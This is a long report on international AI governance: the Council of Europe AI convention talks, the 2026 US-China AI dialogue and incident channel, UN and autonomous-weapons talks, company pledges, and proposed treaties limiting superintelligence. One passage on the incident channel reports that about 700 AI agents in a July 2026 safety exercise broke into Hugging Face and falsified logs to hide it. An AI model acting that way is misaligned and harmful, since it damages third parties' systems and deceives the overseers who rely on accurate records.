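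A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Each of the 46 member states had a vote. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and seven other non-members could speak but not vote. According to the Council of Europe, 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry were also involved, including people from Meta, Microsoft and IBM. China, India and Russia did not take part.

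Twenty-seven of the 46 voting members belong to the EU, which was writing its own AI law, the AI Act, at the same time. In August 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive, told EU governments to hold back from the talks, according to a press report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At the committee's September meeting, the EU delegation said that the Commission and EU countries could ask questions but not state official positions until the EU had decided on a negotiating mandate. Global Partners Digital (2022), a campaign group that followed the talks, called the announcement unexpected.

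EU governments gave the Commission its mandate in November because the treaty might affect EU law. From then on, the Commission's delegation spoke for countries holding most of the votes. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks while they waited for the mandate, and that serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The committee had planned to finish that September, but by June it expected to finish the following March or April, after the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023).

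### How the drafting group closed

The committee recorded its decision to exclude observers four months before the exclusion became news in January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the session of 21 to 23 September 2022 says that a drafting group of "potential Parties" would prepare the text and report to the full committee. This admitted the United States, which had no vote, and excluded every company and campaign group. The report also says that some delegations, which it does not name, wanted a smaller group.

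The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) attended as an observer for business. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) says that the United States proposed the closed group, with support from Canada and Britain, and that the committee never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes presented it as approved. Euractiv reported much the same in January, citing anonymous sources who said that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public and had put pressure on the secretariat, which hoped for an American signature.

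According to all the accounts, the proposal came from the United States. The claim about the minutes is harder to settle, because the Council of Europe's (2022) list of September decisions does include the drafting group.

The committee considered the question again in January 2023. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and several other observers had written to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it work. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting. ICC names Austria and Slovenia among the sympathetic countries. When Britain and the EU proposed keeping the group closed, the other delegations agreed. Austria and Slovenia both belong to the EU, so the Commission's new role may have helped to end the argument.

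Schneider told the observers that they had already influenced the first drafts and that no Council of Europe treaty opened every discussion to everyone. He offered them the following procedure:

1. The full committee, including observers, would meet before each drafting session, and anyone could propose wording.
2. The drafting group would then meet without observers.
3. Within a few days, everyone would receive the new text and an explanation of the changes.
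4. Observers could comment and propose wording again until the end of the next full meeting.

They could therefore see what had changed, but not who had asked for it or what other delegations had received in return.

In February 2023, after someone leaked documents and delegations' positions, the secretariat raised the classification of committee papers from "restricted" to "confidential". According to the Council of Europe's report of the February meeting, Schneider said that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. This is close to Stasavage's argument for closed talks. The committee did publish the chair's revised draft in February and a consolidated draft in July.

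The new classification made it harder for observer groups to consult their own members. Hoxtell also found that these groups had little time to comment and often repeated their written points aloud in the full meetings to make sure delegates had noticed them. He argues that the exclusion violated the committee's terms of reference, which required meaningful participation by civil society. Statewatch found it ironic that governments would write a treaty on democracy this way, and published the first draft along with comments from governments and other participants.

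### Three clauses from first draft to final text

The treaty changed unevenly between the first draft in 2022 and the final version.

| Subject | First draft, 2022 | Positions during the talks | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Some rules only for the public sector | The United States wanted to cover public bodies only, and the EU wanted to cover companies by default | Full rules for public bodies and companies acting for them, and a choice of methods for other companies |
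| National security and defence | Defence excluded | The EU wanted to leave out national security, and the United States wanted to include it | Defence excluded, with a conditional exemption for national security |
| Follow-up | National supervisory authorities and an international mechanism | Delegations debated the international body's name, members, functions and funding | A Conference of the Parties, state reports and national oversight |

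Statewatch read the first draft as applying only to AI systems run by the public sector. But the Council of Europe's summary lists "additional" requirements for the public sector, which suggests that other parts applied more widely. Many of the delegations that commented on this draft wanted the treaty to cover companies.

The United States refused to accept binding rules for companies unless they were working for a public body. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies by executive order but had no general law for regulating AI companies, and Congress was still debating one. The American delegation therefore wanted the treaty to leave companies out unless a government chose to include them, while the Commission wanted it to cover them unless a government exempted them. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the United States.

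The dispute brought the talks to a standstill in January 2024. The United States and several allies threatened not to sign, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The same week, a letter published by SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty. The letter argued that such standards would hand American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body".

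Hoxtell found that companies said little in Strasbourg because they realised early on that the treaty would not burden them much. American firms expected no new direct duties, and European firms would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Judging by the letter, another reason exclusion hurt companies less than campaigners was that American companies could lobby a government that was in the drafting group and already shared their view. The chemical industry had been more closely involved in its treaty because inspectors were going to enter its plants.

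### How a party chooses its rules for companies

The negotiators settled the dispute over companies at their last session in March 2024. Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration later.

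Suppose a bank uses an AI system to reject loan applications. In a country that chooses the first option, the convention's rules, such as those on transparency and complaints, apply to the bank's system. A country that chooses the second could instead rely on its existing law against discrimination. Doing nothing would break the treaty, but the text does not specify which measures are enough.

The declarations so far differ considerably. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, reproduces three of them. Norway will apply the convention to private actors. The EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

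### Security exemptions

The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence, so military matters were outside the treaty from the first draft. Governments disagreed about national security, which also includes intelligence work.

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security. American officials reasoned that any country could eventually join, and that a treaty without security rules would let governments that abuse human rights sign without giving up much. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention, and the United States gave way. Hoxtell's account of the American position rests on later interviews and may flatter the officials involved. But Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also traced the security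 exemptions to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act.

The final text does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with this condition. Most of it repeats obligations that governments already had, and the treaty provides no way to check whether a secret programme meets them.

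### A conference without inspectors

The convention creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It can review how countries carry out the treaty, discuss how to interpret it and make recommendations. It can also consider amendments, help parties settle disputes and hold public hearings. It has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Unlike the IAEA's Board, it cannot refer violations to a stronger body.

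The conference will get its information mainly from the parties. Under Article 24, each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in both public bodies and companies. The conference will decide the format of these reports. The treaty does not require anyone to verify them.

Most enforcement happens inside each country. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one independent oversight mechanism with enough powers, expertise and money. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get information about it and complain to an authority. A well-funded regulator could therefore investigate a government department even though no foreign inspector can. Hoxtell warns that small countries may lack the resources for effective oversight, and that larger ones may do the minimum.

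The convention has no court either. The European Court of Human Rights enforces a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. The court might consult the AI convention when it judges a case about AI, but it only hears cases against Council of Europe members, so the United States, Canada and Japan are outside its jurisdiction.

The parties will write the conference's rules of procedure after the treaty enters into force. The first countries to ratify will therefore have the most say over how much governments must disclose and what role campaigners and companies get. Meanwhile, a successor committee has continued the Council of Europe's work on AI. It admitted 34 organisations as observers at its first meeting in April 2026, according to the Council's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

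### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among those that signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Unlike the test ban treaty, the convention gives no single government a veto over its entry into force. Moldova, Canada and Israel said in April 2026 that they were working towards ratification.

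### Did closure produce the weak clauses?

The main disputes predated the closed drafting sessions. In written comments from September 2022, Britain did not ask for the treaty to cover companies, though these were early views from officials. At the meeting that created the drafting group, some delegations argued in front of observers that the treaty should focus on the public sector. The EU's position on national security came from its own treaties and the parallel debate over the AI Act.

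The committee also made one important part of the treaty less binding in a meeting that observers attended. Experts had prepared a detailed method for assessing the risks of AI systems, and in 2022 it could still have become part of the convention. In January 2023, the full committee decided to develop it as a separate, non-binding document. The convention requires countries to assess risks but not to use this method.

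Closing the drafting group to observers didn't keep the argument over rules for companies secret either. Journalists reported the American position. According to CAIDP, a campaign group that supported the effort, more than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter asking for equal rules for public and private bodies. The signatories failed because the governments they needed to persuade had already made up their minds.

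Excluding observers from the drafting group may have mattered more for provisions that no powerful government cared much about. Digital Watch reported that drafts had lost provisions on health, the environment and human oversight. Observers could not hear who wanted these removed or how firmly, so they would have struggled to respond in time. Civil society groups did influence the duty to assess risks in Article 16 and some wording on the environment in the explanatory report. They might have won more such changes if they had been present during drafting.

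The United States had asked for both the closed group and the clause on companies, and it got both because other governments wanted its signature. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* argues that without flexibility on companies, the United States might have walked out. The treaty would then have been mostly European and would have lacked the home country of many leading AI companies. EU negotiators could also accept the concession because the AI Act would still bind companies in Europe, whatever the convention required.

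So far, the concession has gained only an American signature. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. West Germany and Japan also won easier terms before they would ratify the NPT, but both ratified it in the 1970s. If the committee had refused the American requests, it might have produced a stronger treaty without an American signature. That treaty would probably have had one ratification in October 2026, the same number as the actual treaty.

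## The AI talks of 2026: two powers, the United Nations and the companies

Outside the Council of Europe, governments discussed the dangers of advanced AI in several places in 2026. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents. The United Nations (UN) held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its secretary-general called for a worldwide framework to manage AI risks. In Geneva, diplomats continued their talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. AI companies signed pledges with the White House and with a group of governments led by France.

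The talks so far are exploratory. None is a negotiation of a treaty limiting advanced AI, and no group of states has a mandate to draft one.

| Talks | Who takes part | Secrecy | Procedure | Institution in prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-Chinese dialogue | Two governments | Closed, with short public statements afterwards | Both must agree | A channel for reporting AI incidents |
| UN Global Dialogue and Bridgetown summit | Governments, with companies, scientists and campaigners attending | Mostly public | No binding decisions | A risk management framework with independent oversight |
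| Autonomous weapons talks | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention, with campaigners following | Formal sessions mostly open, bargaining private | Consensus | None agreed |
| Company pledges | Political leaders and company heads | Final pledges public | Voluntary signature | Outside auditors, under the White House accord |

### A dialogue with two names

President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Their second meeting, in Washington in September, produced an outline.

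The White House published its version in a fact sheet late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government confirmed the channel the next day. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

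The two governments use different names for the dialogue. According to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Beijing's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The difference is harmless while the two sides are just talking, but it could cause trouble in a binding text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and no such system may exist yet, so a government could claim that a rule on "super intelligence" did not cover its current models. In 1971, American and Soviet negotiators left a similar problem for later when they agreed on "strategic offensive weapons" without defining the term.

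Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. His usual counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice-premier who has led China's side in the trade talks since 2025, though his role in the AI dialogue is less clear. Tariff negotiators meet often and have direct access to their leaders, which probably helped the two sides agree on the channel quickly. But they are not specialists in AI or arms control, and their meetings also have to cover trade disputes.

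The biggest of these disputes is about AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. China objected. The United States was therefore trying to slow China's AI development while inviting China to discuss the risks.

### What is in writing

The Shenzhen meeting took place on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Most of what the public knows about AI in these talks comes from only one side, and some of it only from interviews.

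| Reported point | Who stated it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and an incident channel | Both governments, September | Official texts |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | United States, September | Official text |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | Prepared speech |
| More cooperation on AI | China, 19 November | Official text |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Television interview |
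| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | Press conference |

Bessent presented the point about military AI as one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's description but much more general.

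Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version would allow a commander to order an attack and let drones choose the targets. The difference matters because the Pentagon had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it.

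Relying on one side's account of a private conversation is risky, as the 1962 dispute over test-ban inspections showed. In a recent example from separate talks on nuclear weapons, CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied it a few days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

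Trump's position is unclear. After the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). At the summit itself he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that he would accept rules agreed with China but not rules from a worldwide body. If so, the American-Chinese dialogue has better prospects than anything the UN proposes, but Trump has not said which regulations he would accept.

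### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments' September announcements left the main practical questions open. Before the Shenzhen meeting, several American experts suggested answers to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster:

- **Which incidents count.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower threshold. He thought an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might trigger a notification by gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.
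- **What the two sides share.** They have not said how much a warning would contain. It could be a bare notice that something has happened, or it could include the model's identity and the cause of the failure.
- **Who runs the channel.** Triolo thought it would need technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that incidents affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.
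- **How governments find out.** Each country would first need rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents.
- **Who may see the information.** Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out who is responsible for an attack by AI agents. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. The attack ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, the US government might have spent a week denying American involvement in good faith.

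A warning can also give away secrets. To explain how an agent broke in, the United States might have to describe what an unreleased model can do, which would interest Chinese intelligence. This is a milder form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a government chooses what goes into a warning but has much less control over what an inspector sees. That control also means that the channel verifies nothing, so neither country can tell whether the other has reported every serious incident. The American-Soviet commission set up in 1972 could at least compare complaints with satellite pictures.

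Expectations are low even among people who support the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Bessent was a little more ambitious in his speech of 10 November, in which he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

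It is unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue that the White House had promised by November. Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But they also have to decide on tariffs there. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July, citing sources, that the United States had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

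### Talks open to every country

The UN's work on AI started with autonomous weapons in 2013 and later expanded to human rights, ethics and economic development, and only recently to safety. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. She told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that safety had met considerable resistance in those talks. Some developing countries suspected that safety was a way to deny them AI, and compared it to nuclear non-proliferation. She now sees more agreement on managing risks.

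In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies to continue this work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and other participants. Neither can set binding rules or inspect anything. Unlike the seismologists who prepared the test ban's monitoring network, the panel does not build or try out ways to verify an agreement.

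Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part in the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never joined a discussion on AI before (allAfrica, 2026). In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's annual week of speeches, compared with three in 2017. That month the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council. The council can invite anyone it considers competent to give it information, so the briefing did not give the companies a role in its decisions.

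On 23 November, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement, and military uses were not on the agenda, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. They expected a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives and heads of AI safety institutes.

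Guterres used the summit to call on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him. He wanted it to include:

- common approaches to testing;
- safeguards and standards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation of advanced models;
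- help for countries that cannot do this alone.

He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The framework would be much weaker than this list may suggest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that it was a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Oversight could therefore mean anything from a panel that publishes assessments to a body that tests models before release. An evaluator without legal powers would need companies to volunteer access, and a country's regulator could demand access only from companies within its jurisdiction.

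The summit's closing declaration is a political appeal from the hosts. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, with most of the one-year deadline still to run, so his successor will have to persuade the two governments.

Small countries had a reason to attend. Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. The American-Chinese channel would not help Barbados in that case, because it only requires the two powers to warn each other. Many countries would also struggle to respond on their own. According to figures Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security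 incidents, while low-income countries have six.

A smaller group of governments may move faster. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models, the most capable ones. They could start without waiting for everyone, as the IAEA's first eight drafting states did, but those eight included the United States. A group without the United States or China could write common rules for selling AI in its members' markets, but could not limit what American and Chinese companies train at home.

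### Autonomous weapons: two more years

The talks on autonomous weapons are further along than the others, but they cover only one military use of AI. Diplomats have held them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts particularly inhumane weapons such as blinding lasers. Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a decision on a binding agreement.

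Before a week-long conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiating rules. The convention works by consensus, and the proposal failed. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. They thus extended the exploratory stage without agreeing on a mandate to negotiate.

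Campaigners blamed military powers, especially Russia but also the United States, and said that most countries supported work towards a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The outcome does keep the military powers in the talks, but they wanted to avoid binding rules and have gained two years without them.

Supporters could move the issue to a forum that decides by majority, as Australia did with the test ban after India's veto in 1996. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, because the same weapons convention had produced only limited restrictions. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A treaty on autonomous weapons could turn out the same way. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the ability to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries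 and a few companies, so those two countries' refusal to join would matter even more than it did with landmines.

Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. On 4 December, a UN conference of the 75 parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Five of them belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its review conference earlier in the year failed to address AI's role in nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

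### The companies' place in the talks

Companies have signed two main pledges. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. The accord has no Chinese signatory and gives the companies no formal part in the American-Chinese dialogue.

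The outside auditors could later be useful to a treaty because they would see records that no foreign inspector can reach today. A future law could require them to pass some of that evidence to an international body, much as in Daley's scheme for joint monitoring. For now, the companies can leave the accord, and no one has to share an auditor's findings with any other government.

The Paris Call for AI Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched, has a wider range of signatories. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Companies can sign such a declaration alongside presidents because it binds nobody. Macron wants to change that by making agreement to its principles a condition for access to markets. If the European Union adopted this condition, it could put real pressure on American companies without needing Washington's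 consent. The EU would first have to turn the principles into requirements that a regulator could check.

Companies also have informal access. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, was at the Trump-Xi summits in Beijing and Washington while the two governments were arguing over the chips his company sells. He was closer to the negotiators than companies were in Strasbourg. But a chip maker's commercial interests differ from those of an AI laboratory, and there is no public record of what part, if any, Huang played in the discussions on AI risk.

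The AI industry has no common position for governments to use. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while those of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. The chemical industry was also divided for years, but by the time it backed a ban at Canberra in 1989, it could judge the terms from a draft treaty and trial inspections. Governments have not given AI companies a draft treaty, so a company's support for a slowdown does not show which inspections it would allow.

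## Who should negotiate an AI treaty: the proposals and the research that tests them

The talks of 2026 have not settled who should negotiate a treaty limiting advanced AI. Researchers have proposed starting with the United States and China, a group of friendly states, or every member of the United Nations. Some have proposed reaching a general agreement first and leaving the hard limits for later. The proposals also differ on who would approve inspections and who could block them.

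### Two drafts with nearly the same limits

The most detailed treaty proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and people close to it. They expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency similar to a UN body.

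Both drafts prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require states to report runs above 10²² in advance. The upper limit is low enough to prohibit a run like the one that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by Scher and colleagues' figures. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

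The drafts differ much more in who governs.

| | Two-power draft | Fifteen-seat draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council at the start | United States and China | Five permanent Security Council members and ten elected states |
| Role of other parties | The council may invite some to its debates or add them as members | One vote each in a yearly conference, which elects the ten and adopts the budget |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Both members | A majority of the council |
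| Keeping an urgent change to a limit beyond 30 days | Both members | A majority of those voting, if there is no consensus |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All parties pay, on a scale based on the UN's |

The rule for changing limits matters because AI methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, three years from now a run of about 3.7 × 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. After a little more than four years, a run with the same result could be small enough to escape reporting. Both drafts restrict research into better methods, which should slow this improvement, and both let the head of the technical staff tighten a limit immediately for 30 days. Under the two-power draft, either the United States or China could then let the tighter limit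 lapse.

### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because developers there train most of the leading models. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The two governments would therefore agree on terms that suit their own interests and then recruit everyone else. They could offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would deny advanced chips to states that stayed out and could also sanction them. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could disrupt the work by other means.

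The council would approve challenge inspections, and it could act only by consensus. As worded, Article III of the draft would therefore let either power block an inspection of its own data centres. The council is closer to the two-member American-Soviet commission of 1972 than to the IAEA's Board of Governors, to which Scher and colleagues compare it. They also want each power to keep using its own intelligence services to check on the other. That might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but countries without such services would have to trust what the two powers told them.

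States with no say in the rules may also see them as illegitimate and have less reason to follow them. Scher and colleagues reply that two such influential countries could attract nearly all the others, and that the council can admit more members later. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, they suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

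The NPT's record only partly supports this reply. Almost every state joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons. The NPT survived this, but MIRI's drafters think a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. By their reasoning, the coalition would have to persuade or stop every state capable of building one, including those that resented how the two powers had written the rules.

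### A treaty open to every state

The If Anyone Builds It draft offers other countries more influence. Its drafters acknowledge they are not experts in international law and leave writing a real treaty to "the international community", without naming a forum.

A challenge inspection would need eight of the council's 15 votes, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would keep some control because it would have to approve the inspection team. The agency could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council raised the limit.

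If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. A party could also take such action on its own, even against a state outside the treaty, and the council would review it. The draft justifies this with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is one.

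Worldwide talks may also weaken the obligations, because the least willing states have to accept them. The best counterexample is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties and allows inspections of private factories. But it followed an American-Soviet deal on the largest stockpiles, and the United States and China have no similar agreement on AI. A majority vote on inspections would also deny both countries the veto they have in the Security Council. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

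### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

A smaller coalition would not have to wait for China or the whole UN. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* favours a coalition of democratic countries that would start with an interim agreement and later replace it with a permanent one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

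The main precedent for this idea is Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat was created to build a technology, whereas an AI treaty would limit one. But *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat that would have a monopoly on AGI, so other developers would face limits too.

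Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the American government kept the first Intelsat talks small. In August 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a satellite network with other countries. Within a month, Washington had decided to exclude the UN and developing countries. It feared that the Soviet Union would delay talks at the UN. It also wanted more votes than anyone else, and developing countries were likely to demand one vote per country. It negotiated with European governments and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance them. The group signed interim agreements in August 1964, and the first satellite was launched the following April.

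Each country's votes depended on its international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. The most important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so the United States could go ahead with just those three allies. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

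In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement that would be open to many more states. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, took management of the network away from COMSAT, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

A similar promise might be worth less in an AI agreement. In 1964 all the parties expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could expect a stronger position when the talks reopened. Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AI could grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. A successful AGI project might widen that lead.

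Intelsat offers even less guidance on inspections and sanctions. It did not need to search for hidden satellite networks, and the rival system that the Soviet Union started in 1971 stayed small and did little harm. Forethought leaves enforcement for future work. It also admits that including China could reduce the danger of a race or a war, though a small group of allies could share military technology more easily. One compromise would be to give the founders full access to the technology and offer later members less.

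A coalition could also use access to its markets to pressure foreign companies. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. This would work best against companies that sell abroad and would do little about a secret government project.

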